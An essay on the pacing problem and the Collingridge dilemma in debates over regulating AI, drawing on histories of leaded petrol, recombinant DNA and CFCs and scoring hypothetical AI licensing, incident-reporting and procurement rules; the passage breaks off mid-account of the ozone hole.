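# The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma: is slow regulation of AI a failure or a virtue?

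## What are the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma?

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, is the claim that a technology is easy to change before people know its effects and hard to change by the time they do. Scholars have applied the two ideas to cars, nuclear power, the internet and biotechnology, and much of the argument about how soon governments should regulate artificial intelligence rests on one or the other. Writers often conflate the two claims, but they are different, and a person who accepts both can still think that a late law is sometimes better.

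### The pacing problem

The best-known statement of the pacing problem is that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. It comes from *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) by Larry Downes, an American lawyer and business writer. In a review of the book, *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption*, Selby (2010) traced this "law of disruption" to a 1998 business bestseller, in which Downes had included social, political and economic systems but not legal ones.

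The exponential half of the claim rests mostly on computing. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled every year or two at a steady price (Moore's law), and a network becomes more useful with each person who joins it, so new digital products are cheap and spread fast. The incremental half rests on how lawmaking works. In the United States and many other countries, a bill has to pass two chambers, parties and lobbyists block each other, and judges can settle only the dispute in front of them. Downes granted that these checks reduce the risk of tyranny, but he thought they also make the system badly suited to people who live much of their lives online. One of his examples is the 1984 Betamax case, in which film studios wanted the US Supreme Court to ban home video recorders. The justices refused and referred the studios to Congress, because judges could not apply a law that Congress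 had not yet written.

A later and clearer example comes from Downes's 2015 essay *Fewer, Faster, Smarter*. Amazon asked the US aviation regulator for permission to test delivery drones. The regulator took nearly a year to agree, and by then Amazon had moved on to newer designs and was testing them abroad.

In a chapter of the essay collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, traced the problem to delays in each branch of government. Legislatures can deal with only a few issues in a session and often act only after a disaster. They may then leave the subject alone for decades, sometimes because members agree that a statute is out of date but can't agree on a replacement. Agencies, which write the detailed rules under a statute, must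 produce ever more analysis to satisfy legislators and survive challenges in court, and some have almost stopped making rules. American lawyers call this ossification, though Marchant acknowledged that scholars dispute how far it has gone. Courts follow precedent by design and take years to decide a case. When a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 on Microsoft's alleged abuse of its monopoly, the conduct was six years old and the software market had changed.

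Marchant also blamed the way legislators write laws. In 1990 the US Congress set graduated penalties for states with too much ozone in their air, and tied the penalties to the ozone limit then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed.

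He concluded that, as a result, some technologies develop with hardly any rules, as assisted reproduction and genetic testing did in the United States, while others fall under obsolete ones. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 US provision, banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. They soon found that about half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, yet Congress did not amend the clause until 1996.

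Marchant saw two possible remedies, slowing the science or speeding up the law. He dismissed the first as very unlikely to work for any technology with economic or military value, and spent the rest of the chapter on the second.

His evidence is stronger for the speed of technology than for the slowness of law. For technology, he had long data series on transistors, DNA sequences and patents. For law, he had a handful of cases, which he called anecdotal, and a long list of experts who believed the law was behind. He did not measure the two speeds on a common scale, and it is hard to see what that scale would be. In the Delaney Clause case, toxicologists' knowledge of chemicals already in the food supply changed, so it is not an example of fast technology.

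Some of the lag is also deliberate. Fairfield, an American law professor, argues in his book *Runaway Technology* that the law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it. He says lawyers and judges wait for a technology to mature because they expect a rule made too early to be a mistake. Marchant partly agreed. He thought that regulating nanotechnology in 2011 would have been premature because nobody yet knew its direction or its risks, and that an early rule could entrench an inferior design. He treated such cases as exceptions, although Collingridge had based a theory on them thirty years earlier.

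### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) explained in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Collingridge wrote that at the start, while people can still steer a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify steering it, "but by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

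The first half of that sentence describes the information problem, which is that nobody can foresee a technology's effects before it is widely used. The second half describes the power problem, which is that control is hard to impose once the technology is in wide use. The power problem arises from entrenchment, the process by which other technologies, habits, jobs and interests come to depend on a technology, so that changing it means changing them too. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its makers could have changed its design and use fairly easily, but nobody could have predicted its effects on the air or social life. Seventy years later the damage was obvious, but too much depended on the car for anyone to change it easily.

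Croy rewrote the dilemma as a formal argument, which makes it easier to see where it might fail:

1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them.
2. If they predict, they fail, because early predictions are unreliable.
3. If they react, they fail, because the technology has become rigid.
4. So they fail either way.

The dilemma's logic is sound, so any doubt has to be about its premises. Croy thought that they describe two extremes, and that most technologies lie between them. An electric car in 1990 was a new product, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of a petrol car in 1908. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, made the related point in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a new technology can do harm in a familiar way. A new engine burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what burning fuel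 puts into the air. The information problem is then mild, however severe the power problem later becomes. Parson therefore assessed knowledge and control separately for each technology.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, also observed that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". AI could be considered early because its abilities are still changing, or late because offices already depend on it.

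Collingridge spent most of his effort looking for decisions that people can easily reverse, and he did not conclude that control is hopeless. This work gets less attention than the famous sentence. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his arguments in depth.

### Are they the same idea?

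Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, argued in 2018 that the dilemma is in a sense the pacing problem restated. But in his view it puts more stress on the social causes of the gap and implies a solution, which is to control new technologies pre-emptively while they are still manageable.

The Collingridge dilemma can exist without the pacing problem. If a parliament could pass any statute in a day, the pacing problem would be gone, at least in legislation. The information problem would remain, because members still wouldn't know what to put in the statute when a technology first appeared. Much of the power problem would remain too. Parliament could order a change to an entrenched technology overnight, but everyone who had built a business or a routine around it would still bear the expense and disruption. Similarly, an ordinary parliament could easily keep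 up with a technology that spread over fifty years, yet it may still learn of the harm only after people have come to depend on the technology.

Thierer is right that the two ideas overlap. A legislature that acts late often finds the technology entrenched, and the companies that profit from it help to slow the next law further. But he could call the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem only because he had summarised just its second half, the difficulty of putting genies back into bottles. The first half is the information problem. Collingridge argued that people do not yet know enough at the early stage to justify control, and the pacing problem, which compares the speeds of technology and law, has no equivalent. The information problem also counts against pre-emptive control, the solution that Thierer read into the dilemma. His description does fit some later scholars, who cite the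 dilemma and then call for early intervention.

The two ideas also differ in what they imply about how fast to regulate. If the problem is that law changes more slowly than technology, the natural remedy is faster law, which is what Marchant proposed. The Collingridge dilemma describes a trade-off in which regulators have more influence over a technology if they act early, but know less about it than they would later. It doesn't include a recommendation about speed.

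The term "pacing problem" assumes that the law ought to keep up with technology. The comparison of speeds alone doesn't establish this, and people who accept the comparison disagree about it. In 2011 an editorial in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of China's ruling party, complained that regulation of the internet was lagging behind the technology. Thierer, in *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011), took the editorial as confirmation of Downes's law but drew the opposite lesson, that governments should adapt to technology and stop trying to slow it down. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, accepted that technology may move very fast but held that "the law must not chase it", since the general law of fraud, contract and injury already covers most of what a new machine can do.

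AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as booking travel or paying invoices. Suppose a legislature is considering whether to require a person to approve every payment an agent makes, and it can write the rule now or in three years. Anyone reasoning from the pacing problem will want the rule written now, with a quick way to revise it, because a rule drafted for today's agents may fit later ones badly.

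The dilemma doesn't tell legislators when to act. If they write the rule now, they have to rely on guesses, and payments may turn out to be a small worry compared with errors that pass from one company's agent to another's. In three years they would know more, but by then companies might have rebuilt their purchasing around agents that nobody watches, and the same rule would mean hiring back the people who used to sign things off. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) advises that "Time is not of the essence", because good policy comes from experience. That advice follows from the information problem taken alone. The power problem is a reason to regulate early, and it may already have begun. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) cited a Microsoft figure that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents or bots, though using a bot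 somewhere in a large company is still far from depending on one.

### Kinds of rule and kinds of delay

Ex ante regulation applies before a company releases a product or before any harm occurs, through licences, compulsory tests and bans. Ex post regulation applies afterwards, through lawsuits, fines and prosecutions. Someone who writes an ex ante rule has to forecast what will go wrong, and so faces the information problem. A court can award damages without a forecast, but its judgment may come when thousands of other people already rely on the product. An ex ante rule can still arrive late in a technology's history. Crash-test standards bind each new model of car before it goes on sale, but governments wrote them decades after the first cars.

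Soft law consists of standards, codes of conduct and voluntary commitments that set expectations but that the state cannot directly enforce. It appeals to people worried about pacing because it doesn't require legislation. Its effect on behaviour is less certain. Brian Rappert, who wrote about codes of conduct in the collection edited by Marchant and colleagues, judged that such codes had mostly described what practitioners already did. He saw more value in the discussions involved in drafting them.

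"Slow" is the last word that needs care, because critics of slow regulation use it for three different delays. A law can be late to start, when a technology is in use and nobody has begun to draft anything. It can be slow to pass, as with the American rules for commercial drones, which in 2015 were years behind the deadline that Congress had set. And it can be late to apply, when the text is final and the duties begin only later. California adopted a mandate for zero-emission cars in 1990 and scheduled it to begin with the models of 1998. The European Union's AI Act works in the same way on a shorter timetable: legislators finished it in 2024, and its first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, a date given in Foley & Lardner's *The AI Republic?*

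These delays have different benefits and drawbacks. Collingridge's dilemma concerns a late start, which may let lawmakers learn from watching the technology but also gives it time to become entrenched. Downes and Marchant mostly complained about slow passage, which can be the worst delay because the technology spreads while drafters argue over a text that may still reflect what they knew at the outset. Late application lets companies see what is coming and avoid building on a practice that will soon be illegal, but the rule may be out of date on the day it takes effect.

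## What did Collingridge think should be done?

Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, instead of trying to forecast a new technology's effects. Writers who cite the dilemma as an argument for early restriction leave this out. He doubted the forecasts that would justify a restriction because of the information problem, but the power problem also made him unwilling to wait for proof. He wanted people to ask early how hard a technology would be to change later, which they can often judge before they know what it will do.

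### Deciding under ignorance

The standard theory of rational choice recommends maximising expected value. A decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each a probability and a value, multiplies the two and adds up the results. Suppose a city is considering a new traffic system. Its analysts estimate a 90% chance of gaining £10 million and a 10% chance of losing £40 million. The expected value is £9 million minus £4 million, a gain of £5 million, so the city should buy.

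Now suppose there was a third outcome that nobody had thought of, with a 5% chance of happening and a loss of £200 million. If that 5% comes out of the chance of success, the true expected value is a loss of £5.5 million, so the analysts gave the wrong advice even though their arithmetic was correct.

Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and of ignorance when people can't even list the outcomes. As Croy explained, Collingridge thought that people usually make decisions about new technologies under ignorance, so they can't maximise expected gain.

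He also had a philosophical reason. Karl Popper had argued that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it, and Collingridge took the same view of decisions. Later events can show that a decision was mistaken, but no argument made beforehand can establish that it is right. He therefore rejected what he called justificationism, the view that a decision is rational only if its makers can fully justify it. Collingridge thought a rational decision-maker expects to be wrong, looks for signs of it and prefers options where a mistake would do little harm. Horner, who applied these ideas to computer ethics, added that the values in the calculation are no more certain than the probabilities. People disagree about values and change their minds about them, and anyone who justifies one value by appealing to another has to justify that one too.

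If the city reserved some probability for surprises, as a defender of expected value might suggest, the analysts would also have to estimate how bad a surprise might be. With 5% set aside, any loss above £90 million turns a good purchase into a bad one, and they have no evidence for choosing a figure above or below that amount. Genus and Stirling similarly complain that methods that combine everything into a single probability conceal how little anyone knows.

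### Four tests for a decision

Collingridge's main test is corrigibility. A decision is corrigible if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, and if the damage is small and easy to repair. (AI safety researchers use the word differently, for a system that accepts correction from its operators.) A school makes a corrigible decision if it tries a new reading scheme in one class and tests the pupils every month, but not if it replaces every book in the building and looks at the results six years later.

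Controllability is about changing the direction of a whole project, whereas corrigibility is about fixing particular errors. Collingridge measured controllability by control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision has proved mistaken. A bus route has a low control cost because the operator can move the stops next week, while a tramline has a high one. When nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs because there is less to write off.

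A flexible decision keeps other options open. For example, a region that has many small power stations of different kinds, rather than two giant ones, can close one kind and rely on the rest.

The last test is insensitivity to error. A decision passes if people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and if choosing wrongly would "make little difference to the final pay-off". A baker who orders flour every week will sometimes order too much, but one wasted sack barely affects the year's profit.

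The tests overlap, and Collingridge called the first three equivalent, but they are worth separating because a decision can do well on one and badly on another. A company that buys 200 identical buses can easily change its routes, but if that model has faulty brakes, the company has no other buses to run. Collingridge also admitted that passing the tests is usually expensive. Small power stations give up economies of scale, and the baker probably pays more for weekly deliveries.

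### What makes technologies hard to correct

Collingridge described five obstacles, of which entrenchment is the best known. Another is competition. When companies or countries race to improve the same design, they stop exploring alternatives, and influential people become less willing to question it.

He called another the hedging circle, and his example was electricity. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. Demand then rises towards the forecast, which makes the forecast seem correct, so the planners forecast high demand again. Energy efficiency and smaller stations seem risky to them because they consider only the harm a shortage would do.

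Planners' generous forecasts don't always fulfil themselves. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* reports that the US Department of Energy once expected the country to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had 98.

Dogmatism is the tendency of people committed to a technology to protect it from criticism. Collingridge blamed experts for much of it. He thought they were too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and that they served the large organisations that paid them. He also pointed to unequal funding for the two sides of a dispute, official secrecy, and fields in which a few scientists set the agenda. He did not object to scientists acting as advocates. He expected experts to disagree and wanted institutions that would use their disagreements.

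The last obstacle is scale. Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Lead time matters because people learn from a technology only when it is running. If a power station takes ten years to build, its owners may order several more before anyone finds a design fault in the first.

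### Leaded petrol

Most of these obstacles appear in the history of leaded petrol, which Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* traces from the 1920s. General Motors was behind Ford in sales and wanted to offer a more powerful engine, but the fuel ignited too early, a fault known as knock. The company's chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that a lead compound prevented it. Alcohol also prevented knock, although alcohol made from farm waste would have been expensive. In October 1921 Midgley had driven a car fuelled by petrol containing 30% alcohol to an engineers' meeting, where he praised the blend. Once General Motors and its partners had invested in making the lead additive, he and his superior said that scientists knew of no alternative.

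People suspected from the start that leaded petrol was harmful. In 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. By 1925 about a dozen workers who made the additive had died. At a government conference that May, 55 years before Collingridge's book, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson described the same dilemma. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

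The US Surgeon General had meant to spend two or three days on alternatives, but the conference ended in under seven hours without discussing them. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next forty years the companies that sold the additive funded all the research on it.

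Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati, did much of that research in a laboratory started with $130,000 from the companies. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups and concluded that lead was natural and not very harmful. Critics pointed out that the second group had probably breathed the same fumes. Kehoe eventually saw their point and tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. They had lead in their bodies too, which he again took as a sign that lead was natural.

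*An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (McEvoy, 1979) reports that Kehoe considered lead harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. US authorities now intervene when a child has 3.5 micrograms in the same volume, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kehoe was looking for visible illness in adult workers. But his findings later set the official limit for safe exposure, and Collingridge used the term "Kehoe problem" for a field that a few experts dominate.

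Clair Patterson, a geochemist from outside the field, broke the hold. He had worked out the age of the Earth and had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples. In a 1965 paper, he argued that the lead levels Kehoe thought natural were contamination. He and his colleagues put the lead in modern bodies at about 600 times the pre-industrial level. Kehoe, asked to review the 1965 paper, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

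Regulation came after the car industry's interests changed. General Motors had sold its share of the additive business in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the new US Environmental Protection Agency declined to rely on a 1972 expert report because several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. The agency ordered a gradual reduction in lead in 1973, and the lead companies fought the order in court. The United States completed the phase-out in 1995.

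Late control had large effects. The average American child's blood lead level fell from 13.7 micrograms per 100 millilitres in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026), in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, measured a roughly hundredfold fall in lead in the hair of Utah residents, though they had only 47 samples and local smelters had also closed. Germany moved faster than its neighbours, and the economic costs that critics had feared were insignificant.

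Leaded petrol fits the power problem better than the information problem. Experts foresaw the harm, but no independent scientist had the money to look for evidence of it. The case also shows why Collingridge included the ability to repair damage in his definition of corrigibility. Refiners could take the lead out of petrol, but nobody could restore the intelligence children had already lost, and the lead is still in the soil.

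McEvoy, a doctoral student of Collingridge's, applied the idea of deciding under ignorance to lead pollution when British scientists still disagreed about whether ordinary exposure did any harm. He thought the government would have to decide in "gross ignorance", and that waiting for proof might allow permanent damage to children. So he calculated the cost of each method, such as cleaner petrol or exhaust filters, per microgram of lead removed from people's blood, without trying to estimate the benefit of removing it. If one method was cheap enough, the government could buy it as insurance. McEvoy acknowledged that his figures could not show whether the insurance was worth the cost.

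### Scoring two AI laws and a contract

Collingridge's tests apply to laws as well as to technologies. The scores below cover two possible AI laws and a contract. The first law requires a developer to get a licence from a government agency before releasing a powerful model. The second requires developers to report serious incidents after release. The contract commits a health service to a single supplier for ten years for the AI that reads its scans. The scores are rough judgements, and someone who imagined the details differently could change several of them.

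| Test | Licence before release | Duty to report incidents | Single AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Poor: nobody sees what a refused model would have done | Good: officials can tell within months if the reports are useless | Poor: no hospital works without the system, so there is nothing to compare it with |
| Controllability | Mixed: the agency can suspend one licence easily, but abolishing licensing is hard | Good: the agency can rewrite the form | Poor: leaving means retraining staff and converting records |
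| Flexibility | Mixed: small developers may give up | Good: legislators can still add licences later | Poor: rival suppliers may leave the market |
| Insensitivity to error | Mixed: a badly drawn rule delays safe models or lets dangerous ones through | Mixed: a bad form wastes little, but the first incident may be a disaster | Poor: one fault affects every hospital |

The contract does worst. Its most serious weakness is the lack of a comparison, which also misled Kehoe. If every hospital reads its scans with the same system, a cancer that the system tends to miss will look rare. The health service could use a second supplier for a fifth of its hospitals and have radiologists read a sample of scans unaided. It would pay more per scan, but its decision would be more corrigible.

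The licence scores well as a way of controlling AI, because the agency can stop a product before anyone depends on it. It scores worse as a decision that may be mistaken, because accidents will reveal that the agency approved a dangerous model, but if it refuses a useful one, the people who would have benefited never find out. Companies that have paid for approval also have a reason to defend the system, since it keeps out newcomers. This is rule lock-in, the legal counterpart of entrenchment, in which a rule stays in force after the reasons for it have gone because people have adjusted to it or profit from it. Congress left the Delaney Clause unamended for 38 years, long after scientists had found that its premise was wrong. A licensing law that expired after three years unless legislators renewed it would score better.

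A government can also make it harder to correct mistakes about a technology. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the ground that it was entirely safe. The order silenced some of the people most likely to point out the mistake.

The reporting duty does best, partly because it requires so little. Its value depends on what counts as an incident. The lead industry looked for deaths and severe brain damage, so it missed small losses of intelligence across millions of children. A form that covered only injuries and system failures could miss a slow decline in doctors' own skill at reading scans.

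Legislators have to apply the tests to a law together with the technology it leaves in place. Otherwise, passing no law would score best, because there would be nothing to repeal. A reporting duty, for example, is easy to amend, but if hospitals come to depend on one supplier while officials are still collecting reports, the combination is hard to correct.

### Objections and replies

Croy's main objection was that nobody can know at the start how much corrigibility will cost. In 1908 no one could have worked out the cost of monitoring car exhaust, because no one knew it needed monitoring or had the instruments to do it. A developer can't spend the whole budget on detecting errors, and can't decide how much to spend without some forecast of how frequent and severe the errors will be. Croy also thought it pointless to count options, since every decision closes some and opens others. Only the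 useful options matter, and identifying them also requires a forecast.

Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This is convincing for ranking options. The health service can count its suppliers and read the exit clause in its contract without predicting any medical errors. Croy is right about the budget, and McEvoy ran into the same limit when he could not say how large a premium to pay. Croy makes the more modest proposal that some of the alternatives under development should always be corrigible.

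Some problems are also too urgent for cautious steps. Croy mentions the search for an AIDS cure, where a less flexible approach could be reasonable. Genus and Stirling raise the same difficulty with climate change, which seems to require rapid, large-scale change, but Collingridge advised people to avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. Genus and Stirling suggest that small steps can add up to a transformation, though they concede that the tension remains.

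Genus and Stirling also report the criticism that Collingridge separates technology from society, as if society controlled it from outside. His critics say that engineers, users and officials shape a technology together while it develops. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of a technology obviously includes its institutions. His list of obstacles supports him, since competition and dogmatism concern how organisations behave. The criticism applies more to his use of the word "control" than to his theory.

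Collingridge had more difficulty with the question of who should take part in decisions. He wanted interest groups to share power, each with a veto, and to include people whom officials usually leave out. But he did not explain how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how they could hold their own against powerful companies. Genus and Stirling think that later writers on responsible innovation have not solved these problems either. A veto can stop a bad project from starting, but it can also prevent people from correcting a mistake. If the lead companies had held a veto in 1973, they could have kept lead in petrol.

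Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, question three assumptions behind the dilemma: that a technology passes through distinct early and late stages, that the knowledge people need is a forecast of consequences, and that control comes from outsiders such as politicians. They argue that these assumptions fit modern research badly, because even basic science now usually has a practical goal. People can therefore examine the purposes of research while funders are still setting the agenda, and researchers can take part in the discussion. They do not expect this to remove the dilemma entirely, and they warn that applying Collingridge's criteria strictly might mean developing no new technologies.

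Examining purposes might have helped in 1921. Anyone who asked why General Motors wanted an additive would have learned that it wanted to stop engine knock, and that alcohol could do this as well as lead. They wouldn't have needed to predict what lead does to children. The method is weaker for a general-purpose AI model, because its developers may intend it for almost anything and its customers find uses the developers never considered.

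## Does history show that control comes too late?

Before AI, governments usually brought a harmful technology under control only after it was in wide use, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. In many cases the late control still worked, and the harm from the delay depended largely on whether the damage was reversible. The pacing problem is harder to check against history, because most new technologies never needed a new law.

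### When a lag is a fault

Lawyers were already complaining in the railway age that the law couldn't keep up with technology. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law*, observed that scholars have let the complaint pass unchecked for decades. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, examined what it could mean. She distrusted the image of a race between law and technology, which treats their progress as measurable. In her account, a technology matters to the law when it lets people do something they couldn't do before, and this can cause four kinds of problem.

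New conduct may need its own rules. Railways concentrated economic power and endangered their workers and the people who lived beside the track, so governments had to decide what to forbid. Sometimes governments also encourage new conduct, as when they subsidised railways or required health insurers to cover in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

Old rules may apply to new conduct in ways nobody can predict. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over the frozen embryos from their IVF. A judge had to ask what was best for the embryos if they were children, but the couple owned them jointly if they were property. The trial judge treated them as children and gave custody to the wife, but an appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither children nor property, and weighed the interests of the two adults.

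A clear rule can also cover too much or too little. In 1842 an American court held that a railway worker had accepted the dangers of his job and couldn't sue his employer over an accident, partly because workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Inventors later produced power brakes and automatic couplers, which only the companies could install, but the companies had little reason to do so. Of the 94,787 freight cars built in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. Congress made safety equipment compulsory in 1893, and companies that left it out could no longer argue that workers had accepted the danger.

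Lastly, a rule may become obsolete because the reason for it has gone. An 1872 California statute, passed when nobody could test paternity, presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Courts began to hear blood-test evidence in the 1930s, but California didn't let a husband use it to challenge the presumption until 1980.

If none of these problems exists, the law has nothing to catch up with. The electric can opener, for example, required no legislation. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont magistrate who felt he couldn't decide a case about a butter churn because he found no law about churns. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses pointed out that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and she thought most technological developments were like this.

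Even when the law has fallen behind technology, fixing it doesn't always take a legislature. American courts used to admit a business record as evidence only if it was the original. That rule made no sense once computers overwrote the original with every update, so many judges changed it.

Suppose an AI agent orders 500 chairs for a company that wanted 50. It may be unclear whether the company has to pay, and Bennett Moses was already asking in 2007 whether software could count as a person for the purpose of making contracts. If judges can answer these questions using ordinary contract law, the lack of an AI statute is not a failure. This new conduct may also need its own rule, such as requiring a person to approve the order, but the law is late only if that rule is a good idea. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about whether the law is behind, even if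 they agree about when everything happened.

Legal disputes can begin long before a technology is common. According to *Distinguishing law and behavioral change* (2006), the first case about harm to an embryo in IVF arose from conduct in 1973, about five years before the first IVF baby was born. Courts were also considering the legal nature of railways before trains regularly carried passengers. So judges were not always behind, but they could settle only the disputes that people brought to them, and a ruling on who held the rights to a strip of track did not protect the workers who later died between the wagons.

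### Harms that governments controlled well

The problems Bennett Moses identified help show when a law is late, but not how much harm the delay did. Edward Parson addressed that question around 2016 in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article. He reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety risks, mainly in the United States, and concluded that rich democracies had managed these risks much better than one would expect from the Collingridge dilemma.

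Most of the successes involved familiar sources of harm, such as burning fuel. Governments still acted late, letting millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. Campaigners for control usually failed at first. But growing traffic made it harder to argue that exhaust was too small a problem to regulate, and better filters and fuels weakened the argument that regulation was impossible.

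This is a case of the pacing problem that turned out fairly well, since the law lagged at first but caught up. Parson added that it counts as a success only if nature can withstand the delay without a sudden collapse.

Another group of successes is systems with built-in precaution, such as nuclear power, civil aviation and large electricity grids. People know less about these risks, because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but unusually strong control makes up for this. Engineers add several layers of protection, a small number of competent organisations run the equipment, and hardly anyone objects in principle to strict safety rules.

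Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, so Parson examined its record. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Projected public deaths from radiation at Fukushima in 2011 also round to zero, although the evacuation killed about fifty elderly or ill people. But the Chernobyl accident in 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterward, and scientists projected about 4,000 early deaths from cancer among the five million people who received lower doses.

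Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 and, after tighter controls, 13,200 in 2010. Parson calculated that if Soviet reactors run by Soviet operators replaced all of these stations, the country could have three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. Using the 2010 figure, the switch would save only about 1,100, and even that depends on a disputed estimate of Chernobyl's death toll. If Chernobyl instead caused 10,000 future deaths, as an earlier UN figure suggested, three such accidents a year would kill more than twice as many people as coal did in 2010.

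Parson also warned that a low death toll doesn't prove that people have managed a risk well, because a few decades may be too short to tell. A system with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year has about a two-in-three chance of getting through forty years without one. He thought the many smaller failures at reactors gave some evidence of safety, but he excluded nuclear waste and the diversion of material into weapons, which he regarded as unsolved.

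The death toll doesn't refute Collingridge's complaint about the scale and lead times of nuclear power either, because a reactor can be safe and still be a very expensive mistake.

### An early pause that scientists later relaxed

Parson's remaining successes are cases in which research itself seemed to threaten a catastrophe. The oldest was recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The others were the creation of flu viruses that could spread more easily between mammals and the operation of particle colliders, which a few physicists feared might set off a process that destroyed the Earth.

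In the early 1970s biologists learned to put DNA from other organisms into bacteria, and some worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. The letter had no legal force, but biologists generally complied.

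In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. The agency relaxed them substantially from 1979, as further experience revealed no unusual danger. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

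The information problem was severe here, since experts disagreed about whether the danger existed at all. But control was easy because there were few laboratories, they depended on public money, and the researchers knew one another well enough to argue without much hostility. The pause was also easy to end, with little loss, so it meets most of Collingridge's criteria for a decision that may turn out to be wrong.

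The pause may not have prevented anything. Parson accepted that if the experts knew too little, their assessments were closer to a ritual, and the decision to go ahead was a gamble that happened to succeed. The method also depended on researchers needing outside funding. A biologist who ignored the guidelines could lose a grant, whereas the largest AI companies fund their own research.

### A late treaty that worked

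Governments found it much harder to act when scientists discovered a previously unknown way that a product or process caused harm. Parson's examples include smog from car exhaust, pesticides that build up in animal fat, acid rain and chemicals that disrupt hormones. In each case, industry was already using the product or process on a large scale by then. Some scientists had honest doubts, and companies with money at stake raised more. Parson concluded that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does.

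Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are on his list too. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, helped to develop them in 1928 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Manufacturers later put them in aerosol cans and foam. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, so they would have passed any test a regulator might have run in 1928.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy one molecule after another of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but CFCs were still used in refrigerators and for other purposes. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

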